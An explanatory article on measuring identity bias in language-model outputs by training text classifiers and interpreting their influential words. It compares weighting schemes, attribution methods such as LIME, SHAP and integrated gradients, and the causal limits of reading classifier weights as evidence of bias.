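# Finding the words that reveal identity bias in AI-generated text by explaining text classifiers

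## What it means to read bias off a text classifier

A large language model's reply to a request, or prompt, may change if the prompt mentions someone's identity or suggests it through a name. For example, a model may describe women and men in different words, or answer them differently when they ask the same thing. Researchers looking for such changes soon collect too many replies to compare by eye, and most replies look harmless on their own. So they often train a text classifier, a much simpler program that sorts texts into categories, to predict from a reply which identity was in the prompt. If the predictions are good, the replies differ somehow between identities, and the words that most influenced the predictions are a clue to how. Many researchers then interpret those words as signs of stereotyping.

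That last step is the difficult one because the influential words are those the classifier relies on, while the bias is supposed to be in the language model.

The method appeals because older tests start from prejudices that researchers already know about. Some give a model multiple-choice questions and count the stereotyped answers, and recent models do very well on these. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, yet all 23 models in its own study produced harmful associations when they wrote stories freely. Other tests search a model's text for words on a fixed list, so they miss words nobody thought to include. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) found that a list of documented stereotypes missed the stock figure of the strong, resilient Black woman in GPT-4's writing.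 Scoring texts by how positive they sound would have missed this stereotype too. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) makes the general point that even a perfect measure of sentiment can miss patronising praise.

A classifier doesn't need a predefined list of words. Any word that separates the groups can rank highly, including words nobody suspected, but so can words that have nothing to do with prejudice.

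### From prompts to a ranked list

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model writes different job references for women and for men. They send it 1,000 requests, half with women's names and half with men's. They keep everything else the same because if the women in the prompts were mostly nurses and the men mostly engineers, a classifier could separate the references by profession, a difference the team itself had put in the prompts.

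Researchers collect the replies and label each one with the group in its prompt. Then they remove words that reveal the group directly, such as names and pronouns, because a classifier could identify the group from "she" alone. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) masked "Mr." and "Ms." for this reason in its audit of models acting as librarians. Next, researchers convert the texts into numbers, train a classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If the classifier does better than chance, they rank the words by their influence on its predictions and interpret the ranking.

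The language model under examination, called the audited model, wrote the references but plays no further part. The classifier works only from the finished texts. A linear classifier, the simplest case, holds one number, or weight, for every word, and the ranking comes directly from these weights. A neural network has no such weights for individual words, so researchers apply a separate explanation method to the classifier. One such method is SHAP. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it as a method borrowed from game theory that treats the words of a text as players and scores each by the average change in the classifier's output when that word joins the others. The resulting score, called an attribution, describes the classifier's decision about one text.

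### Turning texts into numbers

A classifier takes a row of numbers of fixed length, but texts vary in length. The usual solution is the bag of words, a table with a row for each text and a column for each word in the collection. Each cell records how often that word occurs in that text. The table doesn't record word order. *Feature extraction*, part of the manual for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?", which produce identical rows. Adding columns for pairs of neighbouring words recovers some of the order but makes the table much larger.

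Raw counts have another weakness, which is that "the" and "is" swamp everything else. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying how often a word occurs in a text (term frequency) by a measure of how rare the word is across all the texts (inverse document frequency):

tf-idf(word, text) = tf(word, text) × idf(word)

In a simple version, idf(word) = ln(n / df), where n is the number of texts and df is the number of texts that contain the word. A word found in every text then scores ln(1), which is zero. The default in scikit-learn is slightly different:

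idf(word) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)) + 1

The final "+ 1" keeps a word found in every text from scoring zero. The software then divides each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared scores), so that long texts do not outweigh short ones.

Take two tiny texts. Text A is "warm smile, warm voice" and text B is "firm voice".

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Simple TF-IDF, A | Simple TF-IDF, B | scikit-learn default, A | scikit-learn default, B |
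|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 2 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| smile | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| firm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.81 |
| voice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The word in the last row, "voice", occurs once in each text, and the simple formula gives it no weight. Under the default settings it scores almost twice as high in B, only because B has fewer other words. If a model wrote shorter references for men, a classifier could treat "voice" as a sign of a man even though the model used the word equally often for men and women. The difference in length would be real, but a reader of the word list would mistake it for a difference in word choice.

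### Better than guessing

A table of this kind is very wide. By scikit-learn's estimate, 10,000 short texts such as emails use around 100,000 different words, and more than 99% of the cells are typically zero. With so many columns, a classifier can nearly always find some combination of words that fits the texts it trained on, even if the labels are meaningless, which is called overfitting. In the extreme case described in scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a program that repeats the labels it has already received gets a perfect score on those texts but predicts nothing useful about new data.

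Researchers therefore keep the training texts separate from the test texts. When texts are limited, cross-validation makes better use of them. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. They then average the five accuracies. They should recalculate idf in each round from the training texts alone, because otherwise information about the test texts leaks into the training.

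Related texts also need to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. The scikit-learn manual gives the example of several measurements from one patient. If some are used for training and others for testing, the classifier may score well by recognising the patient. The nearest equivalent here is a batch of replies to one prompt, or to one person's name.

The accuracy must then be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing. The chance level is 50% for two groups of equal size and 16.7% for six. It is higher when the groups are unequal. For example, if nine texts in ten concern women, a classifier that always answers "woman" is right 90% of the time. The separability of the groups' texts is the amount by which the accuracy exceeds chance.

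A classifier can partly separate two groups by luck. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, where small samples are common, cites a demonstration that classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on a two-way task whose labels carry no information. The accuracy that luck can explain depends on the number of test cases. According to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, a study of brain recordings, a two-way classifier with 200 cases must exceed 56% to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, meaning that guessing would do as well less than one time in twenty. With 2,500 cases, the same formula gives a threshold of about 51.6%. A large audit can therefore find a difference that is statistically significant but very small, and the ranked words behind it may each differ only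 slightly between the groups.

A classifier's failure to beat chance is also weaker evidence of no bias than it seems. A classifier that counts words ignores their order, so two sets of references could use the same words to praise one group and criticize the other.

### Group classifiers and bias detectors

The team that studied job references trained a group classifier, which predicts which identity was in the prompt. Its labels come from the prompts, so nobody has to judge whether a text is offensive. If "warm" has a lot of influence on the predictions, that is probably because the word appears more often in one group's references, and nobody has yet judged whether that difference is a stereotype.

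Other studies use a bias detector, which learns from labelled examples to classify texts as stereotyped, biased or toxic. *IndiCASA* (2025), a project on bias in the Indian context, trains a small neural network on sentences labelled "stereotypical" or "anti-stereotypical". Somebody has therefore made the moral judgement before the audited model writes anything. The words that influence a bias detector reflect what appeared with each label in the training examples. They may have no connection with how the audited model treats one group compared with another. For example, a detector could flag "warm" in every reference, for women and men alike.

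What the top words reveal therefore depends on where the training examples came from. *Ben-Misandry* (2026) describes a classifier that detects hatred against men in Bengali text, trained on comments written by GPT-4.1. SHAP, LIME (an explanation method that fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of a text) and a plain comparison of word frequencies all picked out the same top words. *Ben-Misandry* does not treat this agreement as solid confirmation, because all three calculations used the same synthetic comments and could agree even if the classifier had learned a quirk of that text. For example, a word like *kastodi* ("custody") may predict hatred partly because GPT-4.1 uses a narrower range of themes than real people do.

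*StereoDetect* (2025) concludes more confidently that a stereotype detector "is interpreting the task properly", because the group, the trait and the words that link them got high SHAP scores, much as they would from a person. The scores are not enough to show this. If a trait appears in the training sentences mostly when the label is "stereotype", it can get a high score by association alone, and the result will look just as sensible to a human reader.

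### Difference, stereotype, harm

Even a sound group classifier shows only that two sets of texts differ, which doesn't establish harm. Le Jeune and colleagues' study used no such classifier, but it shows the gap clearly because it looked for associations first and asked about harm afterwards. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 stories, fixing one attribute of the main character and leaving the rest open. They looked for attributes that appeared at least twice as often as their overall rate would predict, and found 1,580 distinct associations. They then asked 247 people in Britain which of these reinforced a harmful stereotype. About 15% received a median rating of at least four on a five-point scale, a fairly strict threshold. For instance, ten of the models tended to make high-income characters Jewish. Most of the other associations were as ordinary as old people being retired.

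Some differences are desirable. A librarian who answers a professor and a first-year student in the same words is probably serving one of them badly. Wang and colleagues treat much of what their classifiers picked up as accommodation of people's different needs.

Whether a difference counts as a stereotype depends on the definition used. Cheng and colleagues count a trait as a stereotype if there is documentation that people broadly associate it with a group in a way that reinforces existing social hierarchies. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping by what an utterance does, which is to present members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and to treat the trait as a mark of truly belonging. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine". They also hold that stereotypes can be flattering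 or neutral, as with the idea of the "model minority".

Under the second definition, a single word cannot be a stereotype. A bag of words records "masculine" the same way in that sentence as in one that mocks the idea, so someone has to go back to the text to see how the word is used.

Whether biased text causes harm is a further question. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes a common distinction, due to Kate Crawford, between allocational harm, where a system gives some groups less of a resource or opportunity, and representational harm, where it portrays them in a discriminatory way. If an applicant loses a job because of a cold reference, the harm is allocational, whereas lists of influential words mostly bear on representational harm. Corvi and colleagues locate representational harm in an output's effects, above all the entrenchment of harmful social hierarchies.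 They argue that some of these effects occur as soon as the system produces the text, and others occur later, in what readers come to believe or feel. A classifier trained on the texts alone cannot measure the effects on readers.

### Where an influential word comes from

"Warm" might top the list for women's references because the audited model uses the word more often about women, which a count in the original replies would confirm. It might also top the list because of the classifier, which could be responding to how the software scales short texts, as with "voice" above, or to a word that merely accompanies something else. In that case, a different classifier could produce a different ranking from the same references.

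The bias can also come from the person reading the list, even when the word is really in the text and the ranking is accurate. *Invisible Influences* (2026) uses LIME to rank influential words for several language models and treats each list as a description of the model's bias. For Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the words include "Gender", "Race" and "Disability", which the paper interprets as "explicit identity bias". For Gemma-3n, they include "equity", "accessibility" and "representation", which it interprets as a leaning toward fairness. But a reply warning an employer against discrimination will also contain the word "gender", and a reply mocking diversity policies may well contain "equity".

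## How the influential words are calculated

Different ranking methods can produce different lists of influential words from the same job references, because some favour very common words and others very rare ones. Some methods need a classifier, while others only compare word counts, which makes them a useful check on the classifier.

### Logistic regression

Wang and colleagues took their influential words from logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives a probability for each group. With two groups, it adds up a score for the text:

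score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a number from the text's row in the table, such as the count of a word. Each w is that word's weight, and b is the score of a text that contains none of the words. The score is the log-odds of one group, meaning the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of that group. The software converts it back into a probability with

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

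During training, the software searches for the weights that best fit the labels. It usually adds a penalty for large weights to limit overfitting.

Suppose a classifier that predicts "woman" has b = −0.2, a weight of +0.7 for "warm", a weight of −0.9 for "brilliant" and zero for everything else. A reference reads "a warm colleague, a warm teacher and a brilliant analyst". Its score is −0.2 + (2 × 0.7) − 0.9 = 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 57%. A third "warm" would add 0.7 to the score, which multiplies the odds by an odds ratio of e^0.7, or about 2. The probability would rise to 73%. In a reference already at 98%, the same word would raise the probability only to 99%.

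A word's weight describes how one more unit of that word changes the odds if every other word stays the same, which is rarely true of real texts because words tend to occur together. The size of that unit is easy to forget. When Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3.1's replies to male and female library users, they found only one significant word, "dear", with a weight of −7.91 (negative weights indicate female). Since e^7.91 is about 2,700, they concluded that the presence of "dear" makes the classifier roughly 2,700 times more likely to infer a female user. Yet "dear" appeared in 66.2% of the replies to women and 48.4% of the replies to men, so the odds of a reply containing it were only about 2.1 times as high for women.

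The gap probably arises because the features were TF-IDF scores. If each row has a length of one, as it does by default in scikit-learn, a reply would score one for "dear" only if it contained no other word in the table. If the word scored 0.1 in a typical reply, its presence would multiply the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which is close to the raw comparison.

The same slip weakens one of the study's two filters. Wang and colleagues discarded any weight smaller than ln(2), about 0.69, reasoning that a word's presence should at least double or halve the odds. But a weight of that size changes the odds by only 7% for a word that scores 0.1.

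Their other filter, a significance test, was stricter. Dividing a weight by its standard error (an estimate of how much the weight would vary from sample to sample) gives a z-score, which is then converted to a p-value. A penalty on large weights distorts this calculation, so they fitted a second logistic regression without one. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For a table of 120 words, the size they used for most of the models, the threshold is about 0.0004.

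### Support vector machines and more than two groups

A linear support vector machine, or SVM, adds up the same kind of score and chooses the group by its sign. The training is different. The software looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and it accepts some texts on the wrong side at a cost. If y is +1 for texts from one group and −1 for texts from the other, it minimises

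½(w₁² + … + wₖ²) + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y × score)

The sum runs over the training texts, and C sets how heavily errors are penalized. A text well inside its own side of the boundary adds nothing to the sum, so the weights depend on the texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. As with logistic regression, a weight's sign shows the direction of a feature's effect, and its size shows how much the score changes per unit of that feature. But SVM weights don't convert into odds and have no standard p-value.

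Cheng and colleagues used an SVM to check the words in their study of how GPT models describe people of different identities. Their features were relative frequencies, so a word used once in a 100-word text has the value 0.01. A rare word would need a very large weight to affect the score, but SVM training penalises large weights. Words that recur within a text or appear in many texts therefore tend to rank higher.

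That study had 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity, but an SVM separates only two groups. The usual solution is one-vs-all classification, which trains a separate classifier to distinguish each group from all the others. Researchers then list the words with the highest positive weights in each classifier. Because each group is much smaller than the others combined, the chance level for each of the 15 classifiers is 93%.

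One-vs-all also changes which words can rank highly. In GPT-4's descriptions, "heritage" distinguished Black, Asian and Latino people from white people. It is much less useful for distinguishing Black people from everyone else, because descriptions of Asian and Latino people also contain it.

The alternative is to choose one group as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this for six kinds of library user, so each of their weights compares a group with undergraduates. They then averaged the statistically significant weights across the audited models. For "dear" in replies to faculty, the individual weights ranged from +44.9 for GPT-4o to −60.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average across models was −9.2, which suggests a mild tendency to avoid the word and describes neither of these two models.

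### Comparing word counts directly

In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) argued against using a classifier to compare the language of two groups, because it predicts the group from the words when the group is what influences the words. In the US Senate speeches they studied, a speaker's party plausibly affects word choice, not the reverse. The party is also already known, so there is no need to predict it. The argument applies even better to an audit, because the researchers themselves put the identity in the prompt. A classifier does add a test, on new texts, of whether the differences taken together are large enough to tell the groups apart.

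Simple comparisons of word counts can pick out uninformative words. Monroe and colleagues tried several measures on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because very common words show the largest absolute differences by chance alone. Ratios favored rare words instead. The odds of using "baby" were 5.4 times as high for Republicans, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. With each party's speeches treated as one document, the logarithmic version of TF-IDF gives zero to every word that both parties used, so the top words were those that only one party had happened to say.

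A common fix is to delete function words such as "the" and "of" beforehand. Monroe and colleagues object that this doesn't address the underlying problem, which is that the method ranks words highly for being frequent. They add that deleting function words would also remove "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion.

Their own method makes two corrections. It adds imaginary extra counts, called a prior, to both groups before comparing them, and it divides the difference by its uncertainty. Let y be a word's count in a group's texts and n the total number of words there. Let a be the word's prior count and a₀ the prior count for all words together. For groups A and B, the difference in log-odds is

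δ = ln[(y_A + a) / (n_A + a₀ − y_A − a)] − ln[(y_B + a) / (n_B + a₀ − y_B − a)]

and the z-score is approximately

z = δ / √[1 / (y_A + a) + 1 / (y_B + a)]

Suppose "warm" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about women and 10 times in 10,000 words about men, with a prior count of 2 out of 1,000. Then

δ = ln(32 / 10,968) − ln(12 / 10,988) ≈ 0.98

z = 0.98 / √(1/32 + 1/12) ≈ 2.9

Without the prior, the difference would have been 1.10, so the extra counts pull it slightly towards zero. By convention, a z-score above 1.96 is significant. A word ten times rarer, with counts of 3 and 1 and a prior count of 0.2, has nearly the same δ but a z-score of only 0.9. With ten times as much text at the original rates, the z-score of "warm" would rise to about 9.5. A word therefore ranks higher by z when its usage differs more and when there is more text to show the difference.

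The prior can be flat, with the same small count for every word, or informative, with larger counts for words that are common in general. In the abortion speeches, z-scores with the flat prior still left "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" among the top 20 Republican words. The informative prior replaced them with "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" (the software had reduced the words to their stems). The researcher sets the strength of the prior by choosing a₀.

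Cheng and colleagues made this their main method, using the other descriptions in their collection as the prior. For a combined identity such as Black woman, they kept a word only if its z-score exceeded 1.96 both against white people and against men. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) similarly ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two sets of tasks, so a word ranks high only if it stands out in both.

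Such double requirements help because 1.96 is a lenient threshold when many words are tested. If two groups of texts had no real difference in their use of 1,000 words, about 25 of those words would still pass the threshold in each direction by chance, or somewhat fewer with a strong prior.

Another weakness of the z-score is that it treats every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, so eight uses of "warm" in one reference count as much as one use in each of eight references. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) avoids this by comparing the log-odds of the share of documents that contain a word. On this measure, the difference for "dear" in Llama-3.1's replies is ln(2.1), or about 0.74. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a text that uses a word once from one that uses it many times.

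Jensen-Shannon divergence is another way to compare counts. It measures how far two sets of texts differ overall and then divides the total among the words. Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, describe it as a comparison of each set with an artificial mixture of the two. If p_A and p_B are a word's shares of all the words in each set and m is their average, the word contributes

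m × log₂(1/m) − ½ × [p_A × log₂(1/p_A) + p_B × log₂(1/p_B)]

The contributions add up to 0 if the two sets use all words at equal rates and to 1 if they have no words in common. A contribution is never negative, so a researcher must compare the word's shares in the two sets to see which group uses it more.

At shares of 0.3% and 0.1%, "warm" contributes about 0.00038 to the divergence. If "the" made up 6% of the words about women and 5% of those about men, it would contribute nearly as much, about 0.00033. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015) describes the same effect in a century of books, where a subtle change in "the" or in the use of full stops can have a large effect on the divergence, as can a big enough shift in an uncommon word.

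Cheng and colleagues found that their z-scores, their SVM and the Jensen-Shannon divergence had many top words in common. They suggest that the z-scores and the divergence agreed because all the descriptions came from similar prompts and so used similar vocabulary. But some of that agreement comes from how the two are calculated. With a prior count of 60 in 1,000, "the" in the example above would have a z-score of 3.0, so "the" and "warm" would rank about equally by both z-score and divergence. The agreement with the SVM is more informative, since a word that also stands out in the plain counts is unlikely to be a quirk of the classifier.

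### Removing and shuffling words

The following methods use the classifier again, but they don't need it to have readable weights. The simplest is to delete a word from a text and see how the output changes. In the reference with the score of 0.3, deleting "brilliant" raises the probability of "woman" from 57% to 77%, and deleting both uses of "warm" lowers it to 25%.

Deleting words one at a time can miss a word that influences the classifier. For example, if a classifier predicts "woman" whenever a text contains "warm" or "caring", deleting either word from a text that has both changes nothing, so neither appears to have any influence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found this problem with decision trees, which sort texts through a series of yes-or-no questions. Changing a single feature often didn't change the prediction, so a procedure that removed words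 one by one did badly at finding the features the trees had used.

Permutation measures a word's influence across a whole test set. The researcher shuffles the word's values among the texts and measures the classifier's accuracy again. If accuracy drops from 70% to 64%, the word accounted for six percentage points. The result is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which class the word makes more likely, and the shuffled values may describe texts that nobody would write. A more thorough option is to train a new classifier without the word, though this answers the slightly different question of whether other words can replace it.

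### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, deletes many words at once and at random. To explain one decision about a text, it goes through these steps:

1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
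4. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of at most K words, for example ten.

The weights of the small model are the attributions. In symbols, the last step minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the small model's prediction and π(z) is the closeness to the original. The ranking favours words whose presence makes a consistent difference across many altered versions of one text.

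In tests on classifiers restricted to ten features per text, LIME recovered more than 90% of the features they used. LIME also explained the predictions of a non-linear SVM that sorted online newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. LIME had correctly identified the words the classifier relied on, but those words were not evidence of how atheists write. An audit could have the same problem if, say, one group's replies had been saved in a different format.

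LIME's results also depend on chance and on its settings. LIME samples the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same text can give different rankings. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME. The researcher must also choose K and how quickly a copy's weight falls as more words are removed.

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, replace the random copies with an average over every possible order in which the words could join the text. For word i in a text of M words, the attribution is

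φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here S is a set of the other words, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over all such sets. For example, suppose a neural network that does respond to word combinations is given the phrase "not warm". It assigns "woman" a probability of 50% with neither word, 80% with "warm" alone, 50% with "not" alone and 30% with both. Adding "warm" first raises the probability by 30 points, and adding it after "not" lowers it by 20, so its attribution is the average, +5. For "not", the changes are 0 and −50, so its attribution is −25. The two attributions add up to −20, the difference between 30% and the starting 50%.

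Plain deletion gives a different answer for the same phrase. Removing "warm" raises the probability of "woman" from 30% to 50%, so by that measure "warm" counts against "woman" by 20 points, while its Shapley value is slightly in favour. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because they average over different imaginary texts.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the classifier's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows must never get a lower score. The proof does not specify what it means for a word to be missing. One option is to train a new classifier for every subset of words, but this is infeasible for ordinary texts because 50 words have about a thousand trillion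 subsets. SHAP instead estimates the average output over the values that the missing features could take, usually assuming that the features are independent, and does this for only a sample of the subsets.

For a linear classifier, with the same assumption, the calculation shrinks to

φ = w × (x − average x)

A word's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its count in the text and its average count. If "warm" has a weight of 0.7 and occurs on average 0.5 times per reference, its attribution is 0.7 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.05 in a reference that contains it twice, and 0.7 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.35 in a reference without it. A word can therefore have influence in a text that doesn't contain it.

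Integrated gradients are designed for neural networks. A neural network represents each word as a row of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how sharply the output changes when one of those numbers changes a little. The gradient at the text itself can mislead. Once a network is certain of its answer, small changes make no difference, and the very words that made it certain get a score near zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore start from a neutral baseline, for text usually an input whose embeddings are all zero. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the real text and add up the gradients on the way:

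IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In this formula, x is the input text, x′ is the baseline, F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline. They estimate that 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough, far fewer than an exact Shapley calculation needs.

Sundararajan and colleagues also give a small example in which integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree. The output is the smaller of two inputs, which both have a baseline of zero and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. Shapley values divide the output equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", and it is hard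 to see what experiment could settle it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs singling out integrated gradients fix the path and the type of method in advance, so the case for integrated gradients still depends on those assumptions.

### From single decisions to one list

An audit may produce attributions for thousands of texts, but researchers usually publish one list of words, so they have to choose how to combine the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues add up the absolute values of a word's scores across all the texts and take the square root of the total. The square root doesn't change the order of the words, so the ranking is the same as ranking by the total.

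Adding up a word's scores across the references tends to rank common words higher. A word that scores 0.01 in each of 1,000 references has a total of 10, while one that scores 0.5 in each of ten references has a total of 5. Averaging over only the references that contain each word would give the second word a score 50 times higher than the first. Because the total ignores signs, a word that points towards women in half the texts and towards men in the other half can also top the list, even though its signed scores would cancel out.

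*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) avoids this step by calculating attributions for a whole dataset from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues also propose showing people a few complete texts with their explanations, chosen to cover as many of the important words as possible. This takes longer to read than a list of words, but the reader sees each word in its sentence.

### Phrases and lost context

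A single word can mislead when its neighbours change its meaning. If a model describes women as "warm" and men as "not warm", counting "warm" shows no difference. The word "not" will stand out, but readers of the list cannot tell what it negated. Cheng and colleagues found, for example, that the top words in GPT-4's descriptions of nonbinary people included "not", "doesnt", "neither" and "nor". They suspect that the model was defining these people by what they are not, though they add that the "non" in the label may have prompted the negations.

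The standard remedy is to count n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. "Not warm" then gets its own column as a two-word sequence, or bigram. All the formulas above work unchanged for n-grams. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), for example, uses the log-odds method with an informative prior to find the words and bigrams that are overrepresented among male or female streamers. Function words have to stay in the text, because removing "not" would also remove the bigram "not warm".

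Phrases, however, occur less often than the words in them, so their z-scores are lower. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million bigrams, and each one that occurs could score highly by chance. Phrases also overlap with their own words, so a classifier may divide the weight between "warm" and "not warm" in ways that are hard to interpret. Sometimes a phrase is accidentally counted as a single word. For example, "almondshaped" appears in Cheng and colleagues' lists because the software removed the hyphen.

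Longer n-grams still miss irony, who is speaking, and a negation that is far from the word it negates. A neural classifier may pick up some of this, but as the "not warm" example shows, an attribution method then divides the combined effect among single words, which loses the combination again. Some newer studies therefore describe cues in whole sentences.

| Method | What it measures | Significance test? | Needs a classifier? |
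|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weight | Change in log-odds per unit of a word, other words fixed | Yes, if fitted without a penalty | Yes |
| Linear SVM weight | Change in the classifier's score per unit of a word, other words fixed | No | Yes |
| Log-odds with a prior | Difference in a word's odds between two groups, relative to its uncertainty | Yes, the z-score | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | A word's part in the total difference between two sets of texts | No | No |
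| Removal | Change in the output when a word is missing | No | Yes |
| Permutation | Loss of accuracy when a word's values are shuffled | Not by itself, though repeated shuffles show the spread | Yes |
| LIME | A word's weight in a small linear model of one decision | No | Yes |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Average change in the output when a word joins the others | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Sum of a word's gradients between a neutral baseline and the text | No | Yes, one with gradients, such as a neural network |

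## What a weight can and cannot say about the audited model

The strongest reason to treat influential words as evidence of bias is that researchers can assign the names at random. Suppose the team studying job references tossed a coin to decide whether each prompt would carry a woman's name or a man's, and "warm" then appeared more often in the women's references. An association between two things usually has three possible explanations, which *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) lists for brain recordings: the first affects the second, the second affects the first, or something else affects both. The coin toss rules out the second and third explanations, because the word came after the toss and could not influence it, and nothing else influenced the toss. Unless the difference is due to chance, the name changed the wording.

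Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a formal version with three assumptions. Researchers must assign the names at random, each reply on file must be the audited model's response to the name in that prompt, and every name under comparison must have some chance of selection. Then

P(word | name) = P(word | do(name))

The left side is how often the word appears in replies to prompts that happened to get the name. The "do" on the right means somebody set the name deliberately. If the two sides are equal, the word is unrelated to the name exactly when the name has no effect on it. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole texts. Differences between two collections of texts are effects of the treatment if it was assigned at random; otherwise, the same statistics only describe how the collections differ.

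The argument has limits. It identifies the effect of the name, including anything the name suggests about age or social class. It also applies to any statistic calculated from the replies, so if the model writes longer references for women, the name will also have caused the resulting rise in the raw counts of most words. Finally, the argument covers only the complete set of replies. If the model refuses some requests more often for one group and the researchers discard the refusals, the remaining replies no longer come from comparable prompts.

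### A different question

All of this applies to how often a word appears, but not to a classifier's weights, because a word's weight depends on the other words in the table. Comparing frequencies shows whether the name changes how often the model uses "warm". The weight of "warm" shows whether the word still helps to guess the name once the classifier has taken every other word into account. Random assignment makes the name independent of everything that came before the reply, but the words in the reply can still depend on each other.

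Suppose a woman's name makes the audited model more likely to mention the candidate's children, and mentioning children makes it more likely to write "warm", whoever the candidate is. The name then causes more uses of "warm". But if the classifier also uses the presence of "children" as a feature, "warm" doesn't improve its prediction, so the best weight for "warm" is zero. Raskutti and colleagues use this kind of chain to show that a causally connected variable can be useless for prediction when the data also include the intermediate variable.

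Their framework also sorts definitions of fairness by the kind of irrelevance each one demands. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the protected attribute leave the output unchanged. Proxy fairness concerns whether a feature carries information about the protected attribute that the other features lack, which matters if, for example, an employer's software might infer gender from a reference. The weights of a group classifier come much closer to measuring proxy fairness than the counterfactual fairness an audit is supposed to test.

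### Words that cancel noise

A weight can also be large for a word that the name doesn't affect at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show this with two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here s is the signal, which differs between the groups, and d is noise that has nothing to do with them. In a brain recording, the first sensor might pick up the activity of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second only the heartbeat. A linear classifier calculates

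w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d

The noise disappears when w₂ = −w₁, so the best weights are +1 and −1, or any multiple of them. The second feature gets as large a weight as the first, although on its own it predicts the group no better than chance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

For a version with words, take "warm" and "regards". Suppose the audited model calls the candidate warm in 60% of the women's references and 20% of the men's, never more than once per reference. Suppose it also signs off half of the references in each group with "warm regards", independently of the praise. The count of "warm" is then the praise plus the sign-off, and the count of "regards" is the sign-off alone. A classifier that sees only "warm" can reach 60% accuracy, because it cannot tell a warm colleague from a warm goodbye. With both words it can reach 70%. Given enough text, logistic regression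 without a penalty settles on

score = −0.69 + 1.79 × warm − 1.79 × regards

where a positive score means "woman". A published list would present "regards" as a sign of a man, every bit as strong as "warm" is for a woman. Converted to an odds ratio, each "regards" divides the odds of a woman by six. Yet the audited model uses the word in exactly half of the references for each group.

Adding bigrams to the table wouldn't help, because the new column for "warm regards" would be identical to the one for "regards", and the two would share the negative weight.

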